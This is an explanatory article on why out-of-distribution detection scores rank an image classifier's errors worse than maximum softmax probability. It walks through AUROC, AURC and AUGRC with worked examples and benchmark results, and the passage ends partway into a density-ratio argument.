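# Why out-of-distribution detection scores catch a classifier's errors less well than maximum softmax probability

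## Two detection tasks and how their scores are graded

An image classifier assigns every picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows none of them. Because some of its answers will be wrong, engineers pair it with a confidence score, a number that should be low when the answer is doubtful. Researchers have designed such scores for two tasks. Misclassification detection looks for the classifier's wrong predictions, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Benchmark studies have found that scores designed for OOD detection are often worse at detecting a classifier's errors than the simplest confidence measure, maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability in the classifier's output.

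### From logits to a confidence score

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse returns the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "cat", and the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the largest of the three, is 0.84. A second photograph gives the logits 2, 1.8 and 0. The prediction is still "cat", but the probabilities are now about 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, so the MSP falls to 0.51. Some papers call the MSP the maximum softmax response (MSR) or the maximum class probability (MCP).

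A system uses the score by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would keep the first prediction and hand the second photograph to a person. Any other score can replace MSP in this rule. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that an engineer can set the threshold on held-out data from a practical requirement, such as "filter only 20% of cases" or "leave at most 5% errors", and that neither requirement needs the score to be a truthful probability. If MSP were a truthful probability, or calibrated, the classifier would be right on 84% of predictions with an MSP of 0.84. The threshold rule and the measures described below depend only on the order of the scores.

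### Two labels for the same input

Each input to the classifier has two labels, which Jaeger and colleagues call the failure label and the outlier label. The failure label records whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and the outlier label records whether the input is OOD. Retraining the classifier can change an input's failure label but not its outlier label, which depends only on where the input came from.

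Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the split with a hypothetical classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. For such a classifier the possible combinations look like this:

| Input | Answer | Wrong? | OOD? | A good error score is | A good OOD score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of ape, clear view | ape | no | no | high | high |
| Familiar kind of ape, half hidden | bear | yes | no | low | high |
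| Ape of a kind missing from the training data | ape | no | yes | high | low |
| The same unfamiliar ape, badly lit | bear | yes | yes | low | low |
| Meerkat | ape or bear | yes | yes | low | low |

The two tasks conflict on the half-hidden ape and the correctly named unfamiliar ape. The half-hidden ape comes from the same source as the training data, so a score that ranks it near the top does well under the OOD label. But the classifier misnamed it, so the same ranking is a failure for someone who wants to stop wrong answers. Flagging the unfamiliar ape counts as a success in OOD detection, but the person who receives the picture will only confirm the classifier's answer.

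The right label depends on what the score is for. Some kinds of anomaly detection involve no classification task, so only the outlier label makes sense there. Jaeger and colleagues object to grading scores on the outlier label in most OOD papers, because those papers start from a trained classifier and name detecting its failures as their main purpose.

How often the labels disagree depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer is still one of the known classes. Examples include blurred or noisy images, medical scans from a different machine, satellite images from another season, and animal breeds missing from the training set. The classifier may get such inputs right or wrong, so all the disagreement about OOD inputs occurs under covariate shift. Under new-class shift, the true class is not one of the known classes,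 so every answer is wrong and the two labels always agree.

New-class shift can be near or far. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) give the example of a classifier of tigers and lions. A leopard is a near input because it resembles the known classes, and a car is a far one. For their test, they used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. They trained on two classes from each group and treated the other three as near. They used data from unrelated sources, such as house numbers, textures and random noise, as far inputs.

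Whether a picture counts as covariate shift or new-class shift depends on the task as well as the picture. Kim and colleagues give the example of a dog breed that never occurred in training. For a classifier that tells dogs from cats, this is covariate shift, and nobody needs to flag the picture because "dog" is one of the classes. The same picture belongs to a new class if the classifier has to name the breed.

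### AUROC and the 2016 baseline

The usual metric for a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen good case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scores would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. In misclassification detection, the good cases are the correct predictions and the bad ones are the errors. In OOD detection, the good cases are normally all inputs from the training distribution, including those the classifier gets wrong.

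If one of five predictions is wrong, it can be paired with each of the four right ones, and the AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence score. If the wrong prediction is the fourth most confident, three of the right ones score higher, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. If it is the second most confident, only one scores higher, and the AUROC is 0.25.

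Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a baseline for both tasks. They first measured how well it separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary test data. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; 0.93 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs; and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, where the classifier got about a fifth of the images wrong. They then measured how well MSP separates test data from out-of-distribution inputs. When those inputs were photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.91 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. When they were typeface characters, it was 0.85 for the MNIST classifier.

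The digit classifier assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong answers and 91% to its predictions on random noise. These probabilities were far too high, but correct predictions mostly scored higher still, which is enough for a ranking. The high average for noise also suggests that the same score may not work equally well on both tasks. MSP separated the digit classifier's errors from its correct answers better (0.97) than it separated noise from digits (0.90).

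A speech experiment in the same paper shows that an input can be out-of-distribution and still be classified correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognize speech sounds in short frames of audio, then added background noise from places such as restaurants and trains. The error rate barely rose, from 29.69% on the clean test set to 30.43% on the distorted examples. MSP separated noisy speech from clean speech poorly, with an AUROC of 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise. An additional module, trained on artificially noised examples to recognize abnormal input, reached 0.95 and 0.98, a large improvement in OOD detection. But the network still classified roughly seven in ten noisy frames correctly, so a system that sent all of them to a person would mostly be sending correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted the module for cases where one needs to know that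 an input is abnormal even though it does little to hurt the network's accuracy, which is a reasonable goal but a different one from catching errors.

Rounding can also distort MSP scores. When a network's confidence is very high, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of the largest probabilities to exactly 1, and their order is lost. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a type of network that tends to give high confidences. For the same classifier and images, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 at 32 bits and 0.95 at 64 bits. A comparison that computes MSP at 32 bits can therefore make it look much worse than it is.

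### Coverage, risk and AURC

AUROC treats the confidence score in isolation, while a second family of measures follows the threshold rule more directly. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system keeps the classifier's prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among the predictions it keeps. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) explains that rejecting more inputs usually lowers the risk but also reduces coverage. The risk falls only if the score ranks the predictions well, as the five predictions show.

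As the threshold falls, the system keeps one prediction, then two, and so on up to all five. If the wrong prediction ranks fourth, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5. If it ranks second, they are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. In the second case, a user who keeps only the two most confident predictions has an error rate of 50%, compared with 20% for a user who keeps all five.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages these error rates over all coverages, and lower is better. With the wrong prediction in fourth place, it is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.09. With the wrong prediction in second place, it is (0 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20) / 5, or about 0.257. Papers often multiply AURC by 1,000, which gives 90 and 257 here. Jaeger and colleagues instead join the points of the curve with straight lines and take the area underneath, which gives 0.07 and 0.237. The difference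 between the two methods shrinks as the test set grows.

Since an input from a new class always counts as an error, AURC can measure how well a score catches both new-class inputs and errors on familiar ones in a single number. That number depends heavily on the mix of inputs. In the CIFAR-100 test of Kim and colleagues, MSP had an AURC (times 1,000) of 75 on familiar images alone. When nearly 30,000 inputs from new classes were added to the 4,000 familiar ones, it rose to 773, but even a perfect ranking of that mix would have scored about 700. When Jaeger and colleagues test new-class shift, they remove the classifier's errors on familiar inputs, so that the result reflects how well a score separates correct predictions from new classes. AURC values from different test sets, or from the two protocols, are therefore not comparable.

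### Why the benchmarks preferred AURC

AUROC is a fair way to compare error-detection scores computed from one fixed classifier, because every score is tested on the same correct and incorrect predictions. Some methods change the classifier, for instance through a new training loss, and this changes which predictions are wrong. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that AUROCs from different models are therefore not comparable, since each is measured on a different detection problem. Most OOD tests avoid this because an input's label depends only on which dataset it came from.

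The five predictions show that AUROC can improve when the classifier gets worse. When the only error ranks fourth, the AUROC is 0.75 and the AURC is 0.09. If a new training method leaves all the confidence scores unchanged but makes the classifier get the fifth prediction wrong too, both errors rank below all three correct predictions, and the AUROC rises to a perfect 1. The AURC rises from 0.09 to 0.13, which correctly reflects that the system is worse at every coverage where anything changed.

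Jaeger and colleagues found a real case in which AUROC and AURC ranked two methods differently. The original paper on ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class, had reported a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax output over many passes with randomly disabled units. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC (times 1,000, lower is better), at 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and, more narrowly, 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10. Both their benchmark and that of Kim and colleagues use AURC as the main measure of failure detection because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy.

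AUROC's insensitivity to accuracy can be useful. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compares hundreds of models of very different accuracy, and AUROC helps there because it evens out those differences. That seems right for comparing how well each model's confidence scores separate its errors from its correct predictions. But someone choosing a system to deploy needs to know how many errors will go undetected, which also depends on accuracy.

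### The case against AURC, and AUGRC

AURC also has a flaw. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the selective risk, which divides by the number of predictions kept. A very confident error enters the average when the system has kept only a few predictions, so it carries a lot of weight. With N predictions in total, moving an error up from rank t + 1 to rank t adds 1/(N × t) to the AURC, an amount that is large at the top of the list and shrinks further down.

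Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The generalized risk divides the number of errors kept by the number of all predictions, whether the system kept them or not. It is thus the share of all inputs on which an error slips through, and AUGRC averages that share over all coverages. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

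The second term is what remains under a perfect ranking, and the first is the penalty for ranking badly. At a given accuracy, AUGRC therefore orders scores exactly as AUROC does, and it improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves with the other unchanged. For the five predictions with one error, the three measures compare as follows:

| Rank of the wrong prediction | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
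| 5 (least confident) | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.257 | 0.14 |
| 1 (most confident) | 0.00 | 0.457 | 0.18 |

Each step up the list costs 0.04 in AUGRC. In AURC the first step costs 0.05 and the last costs 0.20.

Traub and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10 with two existing methods. One had both the more accurate classifier and the better AUROC but ranked worse on AURC, because of a few very confident errors among 446. The images involved turned out to be ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can magnify mistakes in the test data. Weighting confident errors heavily can make sense for a user who keeps only the most confident tenth of predictions, since those errors remain in what the user keeps, but it is harder to defend in a general measure.

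The choice of measure changes published rankings. When Traub and colleagues regraded 13 confidence scores with AUGRC, using the test framework of Jaeger and colleagues, the top three changed on five of six data sets. None of the other scores consistently beat MSP under AUGRC either.

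## What the benchmark studies measured

A novelty score is any score designed for OOD detection. Jaeger and colleagues observed that papers proposing one usually test it only on new classes. Papers on misclassification detection usually keep to familiar data, so the two groups of scores were rarely compared on the same test. Kim and colleagues compared them in a preprint of December 2021, and Jaeger and colleagues did so in November 2022 with more data sets and more kinds of shift. In both benchmarks, the novelty scores were mostly worse than MSP at ranking a classifier's errors. A study from October 2026 found the same for the energy score, which neither earlier benchmark had tested post hoc (computed from a trained classifier without changing it).

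### Which study tested which score

Kim and colleagues tested ODIN, ReAct and OpenMax. ODIN slightly changes the input image and divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. ReAct truncates the network's internal activations because OOD inputs tend to produce unusual ones. OpenMax uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to estimate how likely an input is to belong to none of the known classes.

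FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, includes two other novelty scores that need no special training. Maximum logit is the largest of the logits, which are the network's outputs before the softmax. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal features for an input lie from its features for the training images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) includes maximum logit and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

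| Score | Kim and colleagues | Jaeger and colleagues | Kalita and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | yes | no | no |
| ReAct | yes | no | no |
| OpenMax | yes | no | no |
| Maximum logit | no | yes | yes |
| Energy, post hoc | no | no | yes |
| Energy, after fine-tuning with outliers | yes | no | no |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | vision transformer only | CIFAR-10 only |

The method that Kim and colleagues list as "Energy" is a classifier that they fine-tuned for ten epochs with outlier images. The fine-tuning also made it less accurate, so its poor results at detecting errors don't show how well energy works when computed on an unchanged classifier.

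Kim and colleagues tried Mahalanobis distance but excluded it from their comparison because it failed at OOD detection, and they published no result for how well it detects errors. An earlier paper had reported that it separated CIFAR-100 images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the usual small version of LSUN contains artificial noise from careless resizing, and a detector can separate the two sets by that noise alone. When Kim and colleagues resized the photographs properly, the AUROC was 0.52, about as good as guessing.

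### Errors on familiar images

The smaller of Kim and colleagues' two benchmarks, CIFAR-40, is named after the 40 CIFAR-100 classes they kept for training. It has 18,000 training images and 4,000 test images, and its classifier is a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. The larger one, ImageNet-200, has 250,000 full-size photographs from 200 classes for training and 10,000 for testing, and its classifier is the much deeper ResNet-152. Kim and colleagues trained each classifier five times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

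These are the AURC values (times 1,000, lower is better) on the familiar test images alone:

| Score | CIFAR-40 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.3 ± 2.7 | 42.1 ± 4.8 |
| ODIN | 89.1 ± 4.0 | 45.3 ± 4.6 |
| ReAct | 90.1 ± 3.6 | 67.3 ± 7.3 |
| OpenMax | 162.6 ± 12.2 | 59.1 ± 2.9 |
| MSP of five averaged networks | 47.3 | 29.6 |

ODIN leaves the predictions unchanged, and ReAct and OpenMax changed the plain classifier's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Nearly all of the difference between the first four rows therefore comes from how the scores rank the predictions.

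AURC values are easier to judge next to the best and worst that a ranking could do. For a classifier with error rate r, a perfect ranking of a large test set has an AURC of

r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

and a random ranking has an AURC of r. The CIFAR-40 classifier got 25.6% of the test images wrong, which gives about 36 for a perfect ranking and 256 for a random one. On that scale, MSP was 18% of the way from perfect to random. ODIN was at 24%, ReAct at 25% and OpenMax at 56%, so OpenMax had lost more than half of what a perfect ranking could offer. On ImageNet-200 the scores were closer together, with MSP at 14%, ODIN at 15%, OpenMax at 24% and ReAct at 28%.

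The ImageNet-200 result does not clearly show that ODIN is worse than MSP. ODIN scored 3.2 lower, but both scores varied by more than 4 between training runs. Since both methods use the same five networks, comparing them within each run might show whether ODIN is worse, but this cannot be done from the published averages. On CIFAR-40 the gap is 13.9, several times the spread of either score.

How Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN helps explain both results. They tried temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and input changes of various sizes, including zero, and kept the combination that best distinguished familiar images from a separate set of outliers. One of the combinations, a temperature of 1 with no input change, is exactly MSP. They ended up with a temperature of 10 on both benchmarks, with a small input change on CIFAR-40 and none on ImageNet-200. ODIN on ImageNet-200 was therefore just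 MSP at a higher temperature, so a small gap between the two is unsurprising. On CIFAR-40, tuning for OOD detection led to a score that was clearly worse at finding errors than MSP.

An ensemble, which averages the softmax outputs of five separately trained networks, gave the best result on both benchmarks. The confidence score was still MSP, applied to the averaged output. Kim and colleagues also tried the entropy of that output, which did about as well, and the variance between the networks, which did worse.

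Part of the ensemble's advantage came from higher accuracy, and the rest came from better ranking. On CIFAR-40, the ensemble raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.5%, which lowers the AURC of a perfect ranking from about 36 to 23. That drop accounts for nearly half of the improvement in actual AURC from 75.3 to 47.3, and the proportion on ImageNet-200 is about the same. The ensemble requires training and running five networks.

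### The same scores on new classes

A worse ranking of errors might be a fair price for much better OOD detection. The AUROC values that Kim and colleagues measured for new classes show how much the novelty scores gained in return:

| New-class inputs | MSP | ODIN | ReAct | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-40, near | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-40, house numbers | 0.749 | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.799 |
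| CIFAR-40, scenes | 0.705 | 0.724 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-40, textures | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet-200, food | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| ImageNet-200, various objects | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.880 |
| ImageNet-200, places | 0.833 | 0.838 | 0.863 | 0.860 |

OpenMax had the largest gains, on textures, house numbers and the mixed objects, and the largest losses, on food and the near CIFAR classes. ODIN stayed within about two points of MSP on all of these sets. Results from a further test with random noise varied too much between runs to rank the methods (the standard deviation was 0.14 for MSP and 0.23 for ReAct).

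Kim and colleagues write that ODIN and OpenMax perform well on near and far inputs in the ImageNet benchmark. Their figures support this only for the objects and places, since both methods did worse than MSP on the near classes and on food. In this benchmark, the novelty scores were therefore worse than MSP at detecting errors and better on only some of the new classes.

When Kim and colleagues graded errors and new classes together, much of the damage to error detection no longer showed in the results. On the CIFAR-40 mix, OpenMax scored 769, slightly better than MSP's 773 but well within the spread between runs, even though its AURC on errors alone was more than twice MSP's. New-class inputs outnumber errors in that mix by 29 to 1, so a score can do badly on the errors with almost no effect on its total. On ImageNet-200, where OpenMax also did badly on food and on near classes, it scored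 621 against 586 for MSP.

The mix of good and bad inputs also complicates another of their comparisons. On ImageNet-200, MSP caught near inputs from new classes less well than it caught the classifier's errors, but the difference was smaller than it appears from the raw AURCs. The AURC was 42 for errors and 283 for near inputs, which Kim and colleagues describe as much worse. The near-input test set had 10,000 bad inputs and about 8,100 good ones, so even a perfect ranking would have scored about 192. On a scale from 0% for a perfect ranking to 100% for a random one, MSP scored 14% for errors and 25% for near inputs. MSP was also slightly higher on average for near inputs than for errors, which is consistent with near inputs being harder to catch.

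On CIFAR-40, Monte Carlo dropout also improved one task at the expense of the other, but in the opposite direction from the novelty scores. It lowered the AURC on errors from 75.3 to 66.2, but its AUROC fell on scenes and textures, and its result on the full mix was worse than MSP's (792 against 773).

### FD-Shifts: more data sets and milder shifts

Kim and colleagues tested no covariate shift, so in their benchmark every OOD input counted as an error. FD-Shifts fills that gap. Jaeger and colleagues used six data sets:

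- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100;
- SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers;
- iWildCam, pictures from wildlife cameras;
- BREEDS, a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes;
- CAMELYON, medical images of tissue from several clinical sites.

For each data set, they measured errors on familiar images and then added the shifts that suited it. The two CIFAR sets got 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Sub-class shift added unfamiliar members of known classes. For CIFAR-100, they trained a classifier to name groups of related classes, left one class out of each group during training, and tested it on the missing classes. Images of new classes came from another data set or from classes they had held back, such as four of the ten digits in SVHN.

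The experiments used two types of classifier, a convolutional network trained on the data set in question and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Most results are averages over five runs, but CAMELYON had ten because its results were volatile, and BREEDS had two. Mahalanobis distance appears only with the transformer because an earlier paper had reported the best OOD results for that combination.

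Jaeger and colleagues tuned in a way that favored error detection. They chose the training settings for each score on validation images from the familiar distribution, whereas Kim and colleagues had chosen the settings of novelty scores on outliers. For the transformer, Jaeger and colleagues chose the settings by AURC. They also computed the softmax at 64 bits, which protects MSP from rounding errors.

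The transformer results below are again AURC times 1,000. Comparisons are only meaningful within a row.

| Bad inputs | Data | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| | BREEDS | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| | iWildCam | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| | SVHN | 4.02 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| Errors on corrupted images | CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
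| Errors under sub-class shift | CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| | BREEDS | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| | CAMELYON | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| Near new classes | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 added | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| | SVHN, with held-back digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| | iWildCam, with held-back classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| Far new classes | SVHN, with CIFAR-100 added | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| | CIFAR-100, with SVHN added | 456 | 452 | 470 |

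MSP had the lowest AURC of the three scores in every table row for familiar or corrupted images. Differences in classifier accuracy explain little of this. On CIFAR-100, the classifiers behind all three columns were right 91.6% of the time, and the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.90 for MSP, 0.85 for maximum logit and 0.83 for Mahalanobis. MSP led on both measures, but maximum logit did better than Mahalanobis on AUROC and worse on AURC, which is another case of the two measures disagreeing.

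Sub-class shift, where images come from unfamiliar classes within known groups, degraded Mahalanobis distance more than the other scores. On the CIFAR-100 groups, the classifier named the right group for about 80% of these images. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC for errors of 0.58, not far above chance, while MSP reached 0.82 on predictions of the same accuracy. A system that relied on Mahalanobis distance would hand over nearly the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones.

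With the convolutional networks, maximum logit again mostly did worse than MSP, but less consistently. On familiar images it had a higher AURC than MSP on five data sets, from 5.49 against 4.85 on SVHN to 90.2 against 62.3 on iWildCam, and it tied on CAMELYON. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the two were close (94.0 against 93.0). On the CIFAR-100 groups under sub-class shift, maximum logit had a slightly better AUROC (0.780 against 0.771), but MSP still had the lower AURC because its classifier was a little more accurate. The size of MSP's lead under covariate shift therefore depended heavily on the network.

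### Where novelty scores won in FD-Shifts

When Jaeger and colleagues ranked nine scores with the transformer, Mahalanobis distance placed very differently depending on the task. For errors on familiar images, it came last on five of the six data sets and seventh on the other. It came first on seven of the eleven tests with new classes.

Some of those wins are larger than they look in the table. When CIFAR-100 images were added to the SVHN test set, even a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 47. MSP scored 53.2, about 6 above that minimum, while Mahalanobis distance was only about 2 above it and so removed more than half of the avoidable loss. AUROC rose from 0.98 to 0.99. Whether the improvement matters in practice depends on how many such inputs a system receives.

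Jaeger and colleagues say that novelty scores already lose their advantage on near new classes, except on SVHN. But in their tables, Mahalanobis distance also had the lowest AURC of all nine scores when CIFAR-10 images were the new classes for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and vice versa. Its clear failure on near new classes was on iWildCam, where its AURC was 360, against 267 for MSP.

Maximum logit made smaller but steadier gains on far new classes. It beat MSP on all seven far tests with the transformer and on six of seven with the convolutional networks. The largest gain was for a CIFAR-100 network tested on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs from 200 classes, where maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.94 and MSP had 0.84. Maximum logit did worse than MSP on only one far test, in which a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 received images of house numbers.

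Within FD-Shifts, the best score therefore depended on the kind of bad input. MSP was better for errors on known classes, whether or not the images had changed, and novelty scores were usually better for inputs from classes the network had never learned. The main finding of Jaeger and colleagues was that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failure sources. This finding applies to the range as a whole, so other scores could still beat the baseline in many individual comparisons.

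### Exceptions among the error scores

The softmax baseline in that conclusion is two scores, MSP from a single pass and MSP averaged over 50 passes with dropout. Jaeger and colleagues credit whichever did better. For the convolutional networks, the dropout version had the lower AURC on all six familiar test sets. With the transformer, it was ahead on five but did much worse on CAMELYON images from new clinical sites, with an AURC of 304 against 62.5 for the single pass. This was mostly because the classifier itself was less accurate with dropout (60.5%) than without (83.4%).

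The baseline also looked weakest against learned confidence scores on CAMELYON. With the convolutional network, MSP had an AURC of 10.1 on familiar images and came ninth of twelve. ConfidNet, which adds a network that estimates the probability of the true class, halved that to 5.04. Its classifier was equally accurate, so the gain came entirely from better ranking, and AUROC rose substantially, from 0.89 to 0.96. Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with the option of abstaining, reached 4.08, partly because its classifier was more accurate. The dropout version of MSP reached 6.93. Jaeger and colleagues describe the softmax baselines as "best or close to the best" on familiar data, which overstates how well they did here.

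ConfidNet did not repeat this success elsewhere. On iWildCam its AURC was 143, more than twice that of MSP (62.3). DeVries and Taylor had proposed a score for OOD detection in which the network learns to output its own confidence, and its results were similarly uneven. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than MSP on familiar images and had the best result of all when house numbers were the new classes. When Jaeger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead, it came last with the same house numbers. Learned scores can evidently beat MSP, but success on one data set has been a poor predictor of success on another.

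### Medical images

CAMELYON also shows that even the best score can be much less reliable on images from new sites. On familiar tissue images, the transformer was right 99.6% of the time, and MSP detected its few errors with an AUROC of 0.98. On images from new sites, accuracy fell to 83.4% and the AUROC to 0.79. At that AUROC, MSP scores a randomly chosen wrong prediction above a randomly chosen right one about a fifth of the time. Maximum logit did slightly better than MSP (its AURC was 61.0 against 62.5, where lower is better), but the difference would not matter to a clinic.

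Two benchmarks focus on medical images. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, built a testbed for comparing confidence scores. Jaeger and colleagues list the paper among studies that grade error detection with ranking measures such as AUROC. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) covers four biomedical tasks and concludes that none of the scores it tested reliably prevents silent failures, errors that reach the user without a warning. The CAMELYON numbers show that MSP can be the best available score and still not reliably prevent these failures.

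### Energy and maximum logit in 2026

Kalita and Singh supply the missing test of post hoc energy on errors alone. They took four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, left their weights frozen, and trained only a new final layer for each of four data sets. Two of these, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, show everyday objects and animals. Intel-Scene has six classes of scenery, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans. With three repetitions, this gave 48 runs of 1,000 test images each. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was as follows:

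| Data set | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.794 |
| STL-10 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Intel-Scene | 0.892 | 0.722 | 0.686 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| Average | 0.876 | 0.804 | 0.784 |

MSP beat both novelty scores on all four data sets, and energy was last on each. The gap was widest on Intel-Scene, where the AURC (times 1,000) was 14 for MSP and 45 for energy. Two other simple scores, the margin between the two largest logits (0.874) and the negative entropy of the softmax output (0.870), were close to MSP on average.

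The near-tie on the retinal scans is harder to interpret because the OCTMNIST test set doesn't fully match the training data. The individual images are of the same kind, but nearly half of the training scans are normal, whereas the test set has equal numbers from all four classes. The classifier therefore learned the wrong proportions for the test set. It got more than a third of the test scans wrong, and none of the scores ranked those errors well.

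The average gap of 0.09 between MSP and energy is probably larger than it would be for a fully trained network. Kalita and Singh caution that energy is weak here because the newly trained final layers leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated. They trained those layers for only five epochs. FD-Shifts allows a rough check for maximum logit on CIFAR-10, where Jaeger and colleagues trained the entire convolutional network. The AUROC for errors there was 0.937 for MSP and 0.926 for maximum logit, a gap of 0.011, compared with 0.070 for the frozen networks. MSP did better in both studies, but the size of its advantage depends on how the classifier was trained.

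Kalita and Singh mainly studied a different kind of score, which measures how stable a prediction is when the image changes slightly. They made six edited copies of each image, including one rotated by two degrees, one brightened and one blurred, then combined the share of unchanged predictions with the change in confidence. The score takes seven passes through the network instead of one, and its average AUROC on the frozen networks was 0.819, below that of MSP. On 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, one related method beat MSP, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. It averages the network's predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image and uses the confidence of that average, much as the ensemble of Kim and colleagues does with the predictions of five networks.

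## Why the best ranking for errors differs from the best ranking for novelty

MSP leads in the benchmarks partly because the best ranking of inputs for catching errors differs from the best ranking for catching OOD inputs. These rankings would differ even for an engineer who knew the exact distribution of inputs and labels. Two old results in statistics give the best ranking for each task.

### The best ranking for errors

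Suppose that 70% of the images exactly like a given photograph show a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a horse. The best prediction is "cat", and it is wrong with probability 0.3. More generally, let P(y | x) be the true probability of class y given the input x. The best prediction is the class with the largest P(y | x), and its error probability is

e(x) = 1 − max P(y | x)

An engineer who wants to keep 80 of 100 inputs can expect the fewest errors by keeping the 80 with the lowest error probabilities. Any other selection would include an input more likely to be misclassified than one left out, and swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors. The same argument works for any number of inputs kept, so ranking by the largest true class probability gives the lowest expected risk at every coverage.

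Chow's rule uses costs to set the threshold for this ranking. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the expected cost of keeping x is e(x), so rejecting x has a lower expected cost whenever e(x) is greater than c. Chow (1957) studied character recognition as a problem of statistical inference, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based model to his 1970 paper.

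Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system should keep any prediction whose probability of being right is above 0.8. Whether that probability is also above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference. MSP applies Chow's rule with the softmax output in place of the true probabilities.

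### The best ranking for novelty

For OOD detection, the relevant quantities are two densities. The ID density p_in(x) measures how concentrated the ID inputs are around x, and p_out(x) does the same for OOD inputs. If a system flags everything in a small region around x, the false alarms it causes are proportional to p_in(x) and the OOD inputs it catches are proportional to p_out(x). An engineer with a fixed allowance of false alarms should therefore start with the regions where each false alarm buys the most catches, which are those with the lowest ratio

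p_in(x) / p_out(x)

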